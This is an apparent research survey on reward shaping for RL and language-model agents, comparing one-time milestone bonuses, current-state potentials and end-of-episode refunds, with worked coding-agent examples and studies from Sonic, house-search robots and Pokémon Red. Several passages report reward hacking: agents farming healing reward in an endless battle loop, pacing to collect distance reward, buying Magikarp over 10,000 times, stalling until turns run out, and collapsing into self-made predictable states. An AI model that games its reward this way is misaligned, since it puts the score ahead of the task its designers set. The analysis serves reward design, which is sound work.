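Huang and colleagues then used rewards from a model that compares the agent's behaviour with written instructions, and replaced continuous rewards with a one-time reward for exceeding a strict threshold. This change alone improved scores by 36.5% on average. Giving the reward only once seems to limit the damage from a model that would otherwise reward the same mistake repeatedly, though the stricter threshold probably accounts for some of the gain. They did not test taking back rewards given in error.

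The one-time bonus handles flickering checks better than the current-state scheme. Suppose a milestone is true throughout, but its check wrongly fails at 1% of steps. The one-time bonus has usually been given by then, so the failures don't affect the reward. The current-state scheme gives −b at each failure and +b at each recovery, so about 2% of steps get a reward unrelated to the agent's action. The standard deviation of this noise is 0.14b per step for one milestone and 0.63b for twenty independent milestones, which is more than half the reward for reaching a real milestone.

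A one-time bonus therefore needs a check that rarely accepts unfinished work, even if it sometimes misses finished work, since a miss only delays the bonus. A current-state reward can tolerate an occasional wrong acceptance but needs a check that gives consistent answers.

### What a learned value estimate already charges

Many training methods also learn an estimate V(s) of the return to expect from each state. They judge an action by how much better or worse things look afterwards:

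δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This temporal-difference error has the same form as a task reward plus a shaping reward, with V as the potential. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) make this connection in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. With a good value estimate, the error therefore penalizes lost progress even if the designer's reward does not.

Suppose that the careless run has γ = 1 and no bonuses, and that the agent goes on to succeed in 80% of episodes when A and B are true and in 30% when it has just lost both. If success is worth 10, the values of these two states are 8 and 3. Restoring the old file then gives δ = 0 + 3 − 8 = −5, with no explicit penalty.

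Adding the current-state reward does not change the error if the value estimate adjusts to it. With the refund at the end, the correct values under shaping are V − Φ, or 8 − 2 = 6 before the loss and 3 − 0 = 3 after it. The loss gives a shaping reward of −2, so the error is −2 + 3 − 6 = −5, the same as without shaping.

With a good estimate, a useful detour can also earn a reward. If upgrading the library raises the chance of success from 60% to 70% despite the broken build, the upgrade gets +1, whereas the current-state reward alone gives 0.

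The explicit penalty matters when the value estimate V is poor. At the start of training, V may be close to 0 everywhere, so restoring the old file gives an error of 0 under the one-time bonus and −2 under the current-state scheme. This fits Wiewiora's result that shaping works like a starting guess for the values. Here the designer's guess is that a state with fewer true milestones is worth less. That guess is right about the careless run and wrong about removing the old library in the detour, and in both cases estimates learned from experience gradually replace it.

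A value estimate can also stay poor because its input doesn't show the lost progress. If an agent restores the old file and never rebuilds, its transcript contains no failed build. The training software reruns the checks, so it can penalize the restore command immediately, but the value estimate then has to predict V − Φ without seeing Φ.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar may have run into this problem. When they narrowed the agent's view on the grid that contains a wall, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 runs without shaping did. They suggest that one possible cause is that the value estimate could not learn V − Φ, but they did not test this.

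GRPO, which has no value estimate, usually gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so a penalty lowers the score of the whole attempt without singling out the harmful action. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, add credit for each turn based on the rewards from that turn onwards. Suppose the careless run ends with a message in which the agent declares that it has finished. The sums of rewards from each turn onwards are:

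| Turn | Current-state rewards | One-time bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the build | 0 | 2 |
| Upgrades the library | −1 | 1 |
| Restores the old file | −2 | 0 |
| Declares that it has finished | 0 | 0 |

With current-state rewards, restoring the file scores 2 lower than the closing message, while with one-time bonuses the two score the same. The penalty also lowers the sums for the two useful turns before the loss. Only a comparison with other turns and other attempts can show that those turns were useful.

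Ma and colleagues tested this kind of credit on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as changing an alarm. Their reward after each turn was the change in the share of acceptance checks that passed. Crediting this progress after each turn, instead of only in the score for the whole attempt, raised the completion rate from 65.4% to 71.5% for their smallest model and from 76.4% to 78.7% for their largest. Both versions charged for lost progress, so the gain came from the timing of the credit, and the comparison doesn't show how much the charge contributed.

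## How each scheme changes the goal when its payments are kept at the end

A designer who rewards milestones makes two separate choices. The first is whether the potential depends on the set of milestones achieved so far, which gives a one-time bonus, or only on what is true now. The second is whether the agent keeps the shaping reward it has collected when the episode ends, or the designer sets the potential to zero so that the last step takes it all back. Either potential can be used with either ending, so a one-time bonus is not always kept. The ending determines whether shaping can change which policy is best, so even a potential difference can change it if the agent keeps the reward.

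### Totals for the four runs

With γ = 1, the shaping rewards in an episode add up to the final potential minus the starting one. The starting potential in the worked example is zero, so the totals are:

| Run | Task reward | One-time bonuses, kept | Current-state differences, kept | Either potential, refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Detour | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Careless | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
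| Loop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two schemes subtract earlier rewards at different times. In the careless run, the one-time bonus scheme adds 2 and then subtracts 2 when the episode ends. The current-state scheme has already subtracted reward for both losses when the agent restored the old file, so it has nothing left to subtract at the end.

An agent that keeps its one-time bonuses maximizes the task reward plus the number of milestones it has ever reached. If it keeps current-state differences instead, it maximizes the task reward plus the number of milestones that are true at the end. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also notes that a one-time bonus can change which run the agent prefers.

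This becomes a problem when success is uncertain and the agent has to choose between gambles, even though the worst success in the table earns 13 and the best failure earns 2.

### Reckless and timid agents

Suppose A and B are true and only C, the new feature, is missing. The agent could overwrite the project with a small demo that includes its own copy of the new library. The feature would then run, but the original program would be lost, so A and B would be permanently false and the task would fail. The careful alternative is to build the feature into the original program, which works with probability p and otherwise changes nothing.

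In another situation, A and B are again true, but the feature doesn't fit the program's structure. The agent can stop, or tear the program down and rebuild it around the feature. Rebuilding succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves nothing working.

The next table gives the expected reward from this point on, with γ = 1.

| Choice | Task reward alone | One-time bonuses, kept | Current-state differences, kept | Either potential, refunded |
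|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Careful route | 10p | 11p | 11p | 10p − 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Tear down and rebuild | 10q | 11q | 13q − 2 | 10q − 2 |

With kept one-time bonuses, the shortcut is better than the careful route when 11p is below 1, or p is below about 9%. The agent keeps its rewards for A and B even if it wrecks them, and it still gets 1 for reaching C. Kept current-state differences don't cause this recklessness here, because the shortcut loses two milestones to gain one.

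Potential differences that are kept at the end make the agent too cautious. If a rebuild succeeds with probability q, earning 11 on success and losing 2 on failure, its expected payoff is 11q − 2(1 − q) = 13q − 2. Stopping is therefore better when q is below about 15%. An agent with kept one-time bonuses would attempt the rebuild at any q above zero, as the task requires.

Every entry in the last column is the task reward minus 2, the potential of the state in which the agent makes its choice. Because that potential is the same for every option, the agent should take the careful route whenever p is above zero and attempt the rebuild whenever q is above zero, whichever potential the designer uses.

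Making the milestones worth less shrinks both distortions without removing them. If each milestone is worth 0.1, the thresholds fall to about 1% for the shortcut and 2% for the rebuild. Adding milestones enlarges the distortions. If there are twenty, each worth 1, and nineteen are true, a failed rebuild loses 19 and a successful one earns 11, so the agent should stop unless its chance of success is above 19/30, or about 63%.

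Even a threshold of 9% or 15% can matter, because an untrained agent's success rate is often lower than that. If the agent learns to take the shortcut at that stage, it gets little practice at the careful route, and p may never rise far enough for it to switch.

Timidity isn't always a mistake, however. A user may well prefer a program that builds but lacks the feature to a folder of broken files. In that case the loss of 2 reflects a real preference, and the designer should put it into the task's own reward and choose its size deliberately. The designer can then refund the shaping payments without removing that penalty.

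Ma and colleagues deliberately keep the reward for current-state progress at the end. An attempt scores 1 for success plus 0.5 times the rise in the share of checks that pass. They note that every success still outscores every failure, and that the optimal policies are unchanged when the task is solvable. The second claim is right if some policy is certain to succeed, since no other policy can then score higher. If success is uncertain, the optimal policy can change. In the rebuilding example with three checks, their weights make stopping the better choice when q is below 2/9, or 22%. Because all the checks together are worth only half as much as success, this threshold cannot exceed one third, however many checks there are.

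### Getting the refund right

In Grześ's example of what goes wrong without a refund, an agent can leave through either of two exits. The good exit has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the worthless one has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the good exit yields 100 + 10γ and the worthless one 1,000γ, so the worthless exit yields more whenever γ is above about 0.1.

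The rule that works at the end of an episode is to set the potential of the last state to zero and apply the shaping formula to the last step as usual. Two earlier rules fail. Ng and colleagues ruled out shaping rewards for actions taken *in* a goal state, which has no effect if the episode is already over. Grześ proposed in a 2010 doctoral thesis that the step *into* the goal should earn no shaping reward, but the agent still keeps everything it collected before that step. In the worked example, the closing message would earn nothing and the four runs would still keep 3, 3, 2 and 1 in one-time bonuses.

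Using another constant for every ending is safe only without discounting. With γ below 1, a positive constant would favour short episodes because the agent would receive it sooner.

The rule also applies to episodes that end because the agent runs out of steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero at the goal and in lava but left it in place at their limit of 324 steps. This did little harm because, with γ = 0.99, a potential 324 steps away is discounted to 4% of its size. Many language agents train with γ = 1, which would leave the potential undiscounted. An agent that declared itself finished would then lose its partial credit, while one that kept listing files until its turns ran out would keep it, so a failing agent would get more reward by stalling.

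Experiments offer some evidence that the refund protects the task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts exploration bonuses into a potential-based form and tests them in two small grid worlds, one with a locked door and one with a cliff. The conversion kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and could also speed up training.

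### The last step as a misleading signal

The refund does not change the best policy, but it puts a large reward or penalty on a single step, and a learning agent reacts to that step before it has learned to account for the whole episode. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this on their lava grid. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, so resetting it from a negative value to zero at the end gave the agent a positive reward. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava gave about +0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal gave about +0.12.

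Over a full episode the two cancel out, and dying is never the better choice. Early in training, though, agents with shaping died more often than agents without it. In the first 500,000 steps, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 53.3% with the straight-line potential and 28.9% with the shortest-path potential. When the agents had a narrower view, the figures were 18.7%, 58.2% and 43.0%.

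A count of milestones is positive, so its refund is a penalty. In the worked example, a successful final step earns 10 − 3 = 7, which is still positive. If each milestone were worth 4, the step would earn 10 − 12 = −2, so the agent would be penalized for completing the task.

The designer could subtract 3 from the potential everywhere except at the end, so that full completion has potential zero and success triggers no refund. But the careless run would then earn +1, +1, −2 and finally +3 for giving up with nothing working. All four runs would still total 3, so the best policy wouldn't change, but the misleading reward would now come when a run fails instead of when it succeeds.

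Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried the opposite shift on the grid with a wall, raising the shortest-path potential so that it was positive on the way to the goal. The step into the goal then carried a penalty. After 500,000 training steps, 5 of 10 runs still succeeded less than 5% of the time, compared with 3 of 10 without the shift.

### Methods that score whole attempts

Some training methods, such as GRPO in its basic form, compare only the total rewards of different attempts. With γ = 1 and a refund, each total is the task reward minus the starting potential. All the attempts start from the same state, so this constant drops out of the comparison and the milestones have no effect.

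*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies the related problem of inferring a reward function from comparisons between trajectories. If two reward functions rank every trajectory the same way, no number of comparisons can tell them apart.

Without the refund, GRPO sees one of the two kept totals and nothing about when the agent gained or lost a milestone. Suppose a group of attempts consists of the four runs. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each total and divides by the standard deviation:

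| Run | Task reward alone | With kept one-time bonuses | With kept current-state differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | +1 | +1.00 | +1 |
| Detour | +1 | +1.00 | +1 |
| Careless | −1 | −0.91 | −1 |
| Loop | −1 | −1.08 | −1 |

The current-state differences change nothing here, because both failures end with no milestone true. With the one-time bonuses, the careless run scores slightly higher than the loop run.

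That slight difference becomes large if every attempt fails. In a group of two careless runs and two loop runs, the kept one-time bonuses total 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The scores would be the same if each milestone were worth 0.01 instead of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how much damage this can do. The agents had to predict what they would see next and earned 0.1 times the change in their prediction accuracy at each step. These rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for success. All eleven runs that used this reward with the usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the agents ended up predicting perfectly in situations they had made predictable, and their success rate was at or near zero.

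Cutting the reward to a tenth of its size made no difference. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success recovered to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for ordinary training and 52.6% for training with neither the prediction reward nor the division. Leaving out groups where every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but success reached only 39.6%.

Wang's result does not carry over directly, because milestone checks are harder to game than an agent's own predictions and Wang's software compared individual steps instead of whole attempts. The same arithmetic still applies, though, and it suggests that shrinking the bonus may not make it safe. In the reckless example with C worth 0.01 and p = 5%, the careful route has an expected reward of about 0.5, fifty times that of the shortcut. But if the agent trains on groups of four shortcuts and four careful attempts, no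 careful attempt succeeds in 81% of the groups, and in those groups each shortcut scores +1 and each careful attempt −1. The occasional success earns a high score, but averaged over all groups, training still pushes the agent towards the shortcut.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments on AppWorld, where environment checks supply the progress score, adding kept current-state progress to each attempt's total caused no such collapse but brought no reliable benefit. The completion rate changed from 66.3% to 65.4% for the smallest model, from 72.8% to 74.8% for the middle one, and from 75.0% to 76.4% for the largest. Repeated training runs varied by about as much. Progress brought no reliable benefit even though it added information. In the fully tested method, which also credits single turns, it distinguished between attempts in 55% of the groups where every attempt failed for the smallest model,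 and in 39% for the middle one.

### Crediting single turns

Their larger gain came from crediting each turn with the rewards from that turn onwards. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that basic GRPO also includes rewards the agent received before a turn in that turn's score, although the turn could not have affected them. These earlier rewards average out over many attempts, but they add noise.

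It might seem that turn-by-turn credit would also rescue the refund. With γ = 1 and a refund, the rewards from a turn onwards add up to

task reward − Φ(before the turn)

A turn that gains a milestone now gets more credit than the next turn, by the amount the milestone is worth. But the extra term is the potential before the turn, which the agent's action cannot change, so averaged over many attempts it doesn't push the policy in any direction. It can make training less noisy if a high potential usually goes with a high chance of success, and noisier if it doesn't.

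A refunded potential can therefore guide an agent only if the training method assigns credit before the refund arrives. Methods with a learned value estimate do this while the estimate is still poor. *TRACE* does it by crediting each turn with its own progress and, at a discount, that of the next few turns, so a refund fifty turns later would not count. *TRACE* also adds its turn credits without normalizing them across the group, which avoids the magnification that Wang found. With such a short window, the guarantee no longer strictly holds, because the method isn't maximizing the full return.

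Discounting the task reward as well shortens the agent's horizon, but it also reduces task completion. When Ma and colleagues lowered γ from 1 to 0.95, completion fell by about 3 points for the smallest model, 10 for the middle one and 13 for the largest. Early turns got less credit in long successes than in short ones, so the agents learned to use fewer turns. The drop came mainly from medium and hard tasks that needed more turns.

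### Maximizing the best moment

Max-reward reinforcement learning makes the best reward the agent receives the whole objective. Choosing well then depends on the best reward so far. Veviurko and colleagues proved that if the state includes this record, a learning rule much like the usual one converges to the right values, even when outcomes are partly random.

Discounting changes the objective here too, because a later reward must exceed the record by enough to make up for the delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps after the record must be 2.7 times as large to count as an improvement. An agent may therefore have no reason to continue from an early milestone to a distant goal worth only twice as much.

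In the main experiment, an agent steered a ball through a maze. Rewards rose towards the goal and were placed in every cell, or in every second, third or fourth cell. Agents trained on the sum of rewards did well when the rewards were closely spaced, but with wider gaps they tended to settle in a rewarding cell short of the goal. Agents trained on the maximum reward learned with all four spacings. They also learned to push and slide a puck to a target with a robot arm, which the same algorithm failed to learn when trained on sums.

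Veviurko and colleagues give two explanations. Staying in a rewarding cell adds nothing to a maximum, so the agent has no reason to remain there. The learning target is also steadier, because the value of a state with a record reward doesn't depend on a changing estimate of what comes later. Either would help explain why keeping a record suits exploration. However, they compared the maximum with rewards for being in a good place, which an agent can collect by standing still. They did not compare it with a potential difference, which also gives no reward for standing still.

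The experiments also counted an attempt as a success if the agent reached the goal at any time. In the coding task, however, all three milestones must be true at the end. An agent that maximized the highest number of milestones true at once would get full marks even if it restored the old configuration file after finishing the feature.

A best-so-far objective makes more sense if the software saves the best version and returns it. *MaxCode* (Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies this objective to making programs run faster, where a failed revision does little harm because the earlier program is still available. It doesn't train the model that writes the code, but at each revision shows it the best speed-up so far and another model's written critique of the latest version. Added to an existing search method, this raised the median best speed-up from 2.49 to 3.17 times on one set of graphics-processor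 programs, from 1.45 to 1.61 on a harder set, and from 1.42 to 1.74 on C++ competition programs. These gains come from the record and the critique together.

*Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea from the best moment of one attempt to the best of a fixed number of attempts. Starting each attempt afresh has a practical advantage over a record kept within one episode, because a reckless attempt can't damage what an earlier one achieved.

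## Tasks that require going backwards: experiments with rewards that do not punish retreat

Some tasks require the agent to move away from the goal for a while. A robot in a dead end has to back out, and a video game player may have to go back in order to progress. If the potential measures closeness to the goal, every successful attempt at such a task includes a stretch of negative reward. Researchers working on games and robot navigation have often removed the penalty for retreat. The result depends heavily on whether the reward rule takes into account how far the agent has already come.

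Suppose a robot starts 8 metres from a target, measured in a straight line. It drives to within 3 metres, meets a wall, backs out until it is 7 metres away, and then reaches the target through a door. The table compares three reward rules, with γ = 1 and a reward of 1 per metre.

| Part of the route | Distance to target | Every change counts | Only a new smallest distance counts | Every decrease counts, increases are free |
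|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the dead end | 8 m to 3 m | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Back out | 3 m to 7 m | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Through the door | 7 m to 0 m | +7 | +3 | +7 |
| Total | | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The first rule is a current-state potential difference, and the second is the best-so-far reward applied to closeness. Under both rules, the rewards add up to 8, the robot's initial distance from the target in metres, so the robot gains nothing by visiting the dead end. The third rule replaces negative rewards with zero and keeps no record of earlier progress. It gives the robot 4 extra for the ground it covered twice, and the robot could earn another 4 by backing up and covering it again.

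### The furthest point in Sonic

In the first part of Labyrinth Zone Act 2, a level of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the player has to turn back and go left. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get past the previous furthest point. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau et al., 2018) includes this level among the 58 in a benchmark that tests whether agents can carry skills from familiar levels to new ones. In the benchmark, moving right adds reward and moving left subtracts it. Reaching the end brings the total to 9,000, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for speed.

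The agents act about 15 times a second, so the retreat and return would take 300 to 450 actions. Under the raw reward, with a discount factor of 0.99, regaining ground 300 actions after losing it at the start of the retreat offsets only about 5% of the penalty for losing it.

Nichol and colleagues therefore rewarded their learning agents only for passing the furthest point they had reached in the current episode. They report that this change gave a "sizable performance boost". The claim is plausible, but every learning agent in their tables and graphs trained with the changed reward, so readers cannot tell how large the boost was or whether it came from the levels with long retreats.

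The scores show that removing the penalty for retreat was not enough. The researchers trained agents on 47 levels at once, using either PPO, a common method that trains a policy and a value estimate together, or Rainbow, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

| Final training score | PPO | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth Zone Act 1 | 5,041 | 3,005 |
| Labyrinth Zone Act 2 | 1,338 | 1,421 |
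| Average of all 47 levels | 5,084 | 3,152 |

A score of 1,338 corresponds to about 15% of the way through the level. The figures fit the explanation that the retreat stopped the agents there, but don't prove it. As Nichol and colleagues point out, the changed reward still contains no information about when or how to go back. The reward is zero for several hundred actions, so the agent has to find the way round by chance.

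One of their comparisons suggests what was missing. They wrote a simple script that ignores the screen, runs right and jumps at random. If it gains no reward over 100 actions, it goes left for 70, then tries again. As training goes on, it increasingly replays its best sequences. On the 11 test levels, the script averaged 1,904 points, compared with 1,489 for PPO agents that started from scratch, 2,749 for Rainbow agents and 7,438 for people.

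On one test level, Hydrocity Zone Act 1, the Rainbow agents could go back without a penalty, but they scored 867 points in all three training runs, which suggests that the same obstacle stopped every run. Rainbow agents with prior training on the 47 other levels also scored 867. The script scored 3,896. Its built-in retreat may be the reason, although its random jumping could also have helped, since this level has a door that opens when the player jumps on a button.

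### Counting subgoals or standing on them

Okudo and Yamada report results for two potentials. One counts the subgoals reached so far. The other is simpler and equals η while the agent is *at* a subgoal and zero everywhere else, which gives a current-state potential difference. Both used the same subgoals and the same η.

Ten people with no special knowledge of the method each chose two subgoals for the grid of four rooms and two for a pinball task, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. Five other people all named the same two subgoals for a robot arm that has to pick up a box and move it: reach a position from which the arm can grasp the box, then grasp it.

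| Task and measure | No shaping | Subgoals counted | High only at a subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: episodes until the agent needs under 50 steps | 53.9 | 35.9 | 376 |
| Four rooms: steps per episode at the end of training | 24.9 | 19.1 | 552 |
| Pinball: episodes until the agent needs under 1,000 steps | 101 | 63.7 | 92 |
| Picking: training rounds until 60% success | 110 | 75.1 | 189 |
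| Picking: success rate at the end of training | 63% | 73% | 51% |

Simple arithmetic helps to explain the large effect in the four rooms. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the simpler potential gives the agent 0.0099 for stepping onto a subgoal, −0.01 for stepping off it, and only −0.0001 for each step it stays there. Until the agent has learned what lies beyond the subgoal, waiting looks better than moving on. The counting potential stays high after the agent leaves, so the agent loses no more reward by moving on than by staying.

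The average was 552 steps, with a standard deviation of 455 and a limit of 1,000 steps per episode, which suggests that many runs were at or near the limit while others had learned a short route. The best route was unchanged, as the proof guarantees, but many agents had not found it after 1,000 episodes.

On the pinball table, the simpler potential did slightly better than no shaping, though the difference was not statistically significant. Okudo and Yamada's general conclusion that this potential made learning worse therefore holds for only two of the three tasks. The pinball result may differ because a rolling ball passes through a subgoal whether or not the agent would gain by stopping there. In the picking task, results varied a good deal between runs, which the averages do not show, and the only significant difference between the two potentials was in the time to reach 60% success.

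This is formally close to a direct test of the two schemes, since both potentials use the exact shaping formula, but the choice of milestone makes it lopsided. The agent must immediately stop "standing in the doorway" to make progress. A more sensible potential over the current state would give the second room a higher value than the first, and the last room a higher value still. That potential would stay high after the agent passed through a doorway and would behave much like the count.

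In the coding example, the simpler potential is like rewarding the agent while the library's installer is running and taking the reward back when it finishes. "The library is installed" is a better milestone because it stays true. The experiment is therefore good evidence against current-state milestones that stop being true as soon as the agent moves on, but weaker evidence about milestones that normally last and sometimes break. Only the picking task allows much real loss of progress, because the robot can drop the box, and the results do not separate the episodes in which it does.

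Okudo and Yamada also tried the counting potential with randomly placed subgoals. In the four rooms, where about 65% of random positions lay on a shortest route, agents reached the 50-step mark after 37.7 episodes, almost as quickly as with subgoals chosen by people. In the picking task, none of the random subgoals lay on a good path, and the potential slowed learning even though it kept a record of achievements. Agents needed 175 training rounds to reach 60% success, compared with 110 without shaping.

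### Searching a house

*PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the record rule to robot navigation at a much larger scale. It trains an agent to search simulated houses for a given type of object, such as a mug, using only a colour camera. The agent receives 10 for finding the object and −0.01 for each action. It also receives the reduction in straight-line distance to the object, but only when the new distance is the smallest so far in the episode. Moving away adds no penalty beyond the −0.01, which the researchers say "encourages exploration".

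The rule makes sense for this task because a straight line to an object often passes through a wall. On CHORES-S, a benchmark of 200 search tasks in 200 houses, the agent succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 57% for the best earlier agent, which had learned by imitating shortest paths. Zeng and colleagues suspect that imitation did worse partly because shortest paths contain few examples of recovering from a wrong turn.

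Zeng and colleagues took the reward rule from earlier work on agents trained by reinforcement learning, so the rule does not explain this improvement. One of those earlier agents succeeded 67.7% of the time on another set of houses, where PoliFormer reached 82.4%. Zeng and colleagues achieved this increase by changing the networks used for image processing and memory. They did not train a version with a penalty for moving away.

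Memory may matter more than usual under this rule. The agent can't measure its distance to an object it hasn't found or see its own record, so it has to infer both from the images so far when it estimates value. When Zeng and colleagues replaced one kind of memory network with a transformer of the same depth, success rose by about 5.5 percentage points on average over two sets of houses. Better memory also helps an agent avoid searching the same room twice, so the gain may be unrelated to the reward.

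The agent keeps the distance reward when the episode ends. A robot that starts 8 metres from the object and ends up 1 metre away, on the wrong side of a wall, keeps 7 points for a failed search, which is a lot compared with the 10 for success. Still, driving to the wrong place only wastes time here, since the robot can always drive back, whereas the reckless shortcut in the coding example permanently destroyed the original program.

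*What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the distance reward contributes. It compared two rewards, both of which included an exploration bonus. One rewarded the agent for getting closer to the object, and the other rewarded success and penalized each step. Agents with the distance reward succeeded 85.2% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the others, and took somewhat more direct routes. Because the second reward replaced the distance term with two other terms, the comparison doesn't test whether moving away should be penalized.

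In the same study, an object detector tuned to these houses raised a rule-based policy's success rate from 77.7% to 83.8%. If adding a distance reward raises success by only a point or two in a system like this one, the effect of penalizing retreat could easily be too small to distinguish from variation between training runs.

### Dropping the charge without keeping a record

In *HiRO-Nav*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to search houses, writing out its reasoning only at steps where it is uncertain what to do. They say they use PoliFormer's reward, but the rule they describe is the third one in the table at the start of this section: the agent gets a reward for *any* step that brings it closer to the object and zero for a step away.

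Taken literally, this would reward pacing back and forth. The robot can move 0.2 metres forwards or backwards. A step back would give a reward of −0.01, and the next step forward would give 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19, so each pair would add 0.18. An agent that did this for all 300 actions of a training episode would collect 27, compared with the reward of 10 for finding the object.

The paper's results don't settle which rule the agents trained with, though the code would. Performance fell after the sixth of ten training updates in the first stage, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to an overcautious policy, "such as frequently moving backward to avoid collisions". The rule as written would also encourage frequent backward moves, and the reward they list has no penalty for collisions. But success without written reasoning rose from 49.5% to about 70% over training, which would be surprising if the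 agents had mostly learned to pace back and forth. The researchers trained for only ten updates per stage and kept the version with the highest success rate, so the agents could have begun to exploit the rule without doing so widely. The simplest explanation is that the paper describes PoliFormer's rule imprecisely, but a reader who implemented the description as written would create the loophole.

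In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, every training run failed when the agent was rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalized for moving away. A larger example comes from the video game *Pokémon Red*, in which the player travels between towns and sends a party of creatures into battle. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) rewarded their agent whenever a creature regained health, but did not penalize it when a creature lost health. A complete recovery for one creature was worth 2.5, compared with 2 for an event such as winning a required battle.

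The researchers rewarded the agent for recovering health because they wanted it to heal its party before hard battles. When the agent started the game with a creature called Bulbasaur, it instead collected the reward by prolonging battles with Zubat, a common wild creature. Both creatures have a move that drains health from the opponent, so they could drain each other almost endlessly while the agent collected reward each time Bulbasaur recovered. Before Bulbasaur ran out of health, the agent went to a healing center for one more reward.

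| Starting creature | Heals per episode, with and without the reward | Episodes that reached Cerulean City, with and without the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 12.8 and 1.5 | 85% and 91% |
| Charmander | 25.9 and 2.7 | 53% and 88% |
| Bulbasaur | 399 and 8.7 | 0% and 26% |

With Squirtle, the agent did better when it had the healing reward, defeating the second gym leader, a major opponent, in 27% of episodes, compared with 7% without the reward. Each figure comes from five training runs that varied widely, but the nearly fiftyfold rise in healing with Bulbasaur is far too large to attribute to chance.

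Rewarding only new health records would not have been a good fix here. The party starts healthy, so healing after a battle would rarely set a record and would usually earn nothing. Penalizing lost health at the same rate that healing is rewarded would stop the agent from profiting by repeatedly losing and regaining health, while still rewarding healing immediately. But every battle would then bring negative reward, including those the agent must fight to progress. The player has to lose and restore health many times, so a current-state score suits health better than bonuses for new records. Pleines and colleagues did not test either fix.

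### Walking back with a parcel

*Pokémon Red* also requires a retreat at the beginning, when the player must travel to the next town, collect a parcel and carry it back to the starting town. Pleines and colleagues skipped this errand in most of their experiments because it requires backtracking, but kept it in one. In that experiment, the agent received a reward of 2 for each event and 0.005 for each new place it visited in the episode, and it never lost these rewards. The return trip passed through places the agent had already visited, so it earned almost nothing until it delivered the parcel.

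Agents still learned to make the trip. In this experiment, they got past the errand and defeated the first gym leader in 79% of episodes. Without the healing reward the figure was 97%, close to the 99% for agents that skipped the errand. In at least one run with the healing reward, agents instead settled into fighting near the starting town and having the player's mother heal the party. Agents can thus learn to make a modest retreat to reach a bonus when the way back is neither rewarded nor punished. Since no agent in the study lost reward for turning back, the result doesn't show that leaving out the penalty was necessary.

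The same experiment showed that a plain bonus biases agents towards early rewards. Agents consistently chose Charmander as their first creature, although Squirtle is the best choice against the first gym leader. Reaching Squirtle takes one more button press, which reduces the immediate bonus by only 0.3% with γ = 0.997. But the gym leader is more than 3,000 actions away, where a reward counts for about 0.01% of its size, so the small difference in the bonus outweighed the later advantage.

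A later quest comes closer to the problem of lost progress. The agent must complete three interactions in order inside one house, and if it leaves early, the game resets the sequence. The standard agents reached the city before this quest in 85% of episodes but completed the quest in only 11%. Agents with a memory network reached the city in 49% of episodes and completed the quest in 48%. The standard agents could see which events were complete, so a missing record of events can't fully explain the difference. Memory may have helped the agents keep track of what they were doing inside the house, but each version had only five runs, and the results varied too much to support a firmer conclusion.

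### When a lower score isn't a loss

An earlier *Pokémon Red* agent shows how a reward can penalize a harmless action. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, the programmer Peter Whidden rewarded the agent for the combined level of the creatures in its party, a rough measure of the party's strength. At a healing center, the agent used a computer that stores creatures and deposited several of them, which sharply reduced both the combined level and the reward. The agent then avoided healing centers altogether until Whidden changed the reward.

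The player still owned the stored creatures and could take them out again, whereas the agent in the careless coding run undid work that the task needed. A current-state potential difference would penalize both in the same way because it depends only on the change in score. The penalty also made the agent avoid the whole building, including the healing service it needed. This resembles the agent that refuses to tear down and rebuild a program, except that here the supposed loss was mostly an error in the score.

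Counting stored creatures as well as those in the party would fix that error and still penalize the agent for permanently giving up a creature. Rewarding only a new highest party level would also stop the agent from losing reward at the computer, but it would remove the penalty for every other loss too. GamesRadar does not describe Whidden's change. Its account is a journalist's summary of a video, with no comparison run, so it shows that such avoidance can happen but not how often.

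The party level could also rise without the party becoming much stronger. A man in the game sells Magikarp, a nearly useless creature that adds five levels to the party, and the agent bought it more than 10,000 times during training. A one-time bonus for higher levels would reward the purchase just as a current-state reward does, because the level rises and stays higher while Magikarp remains in the party.

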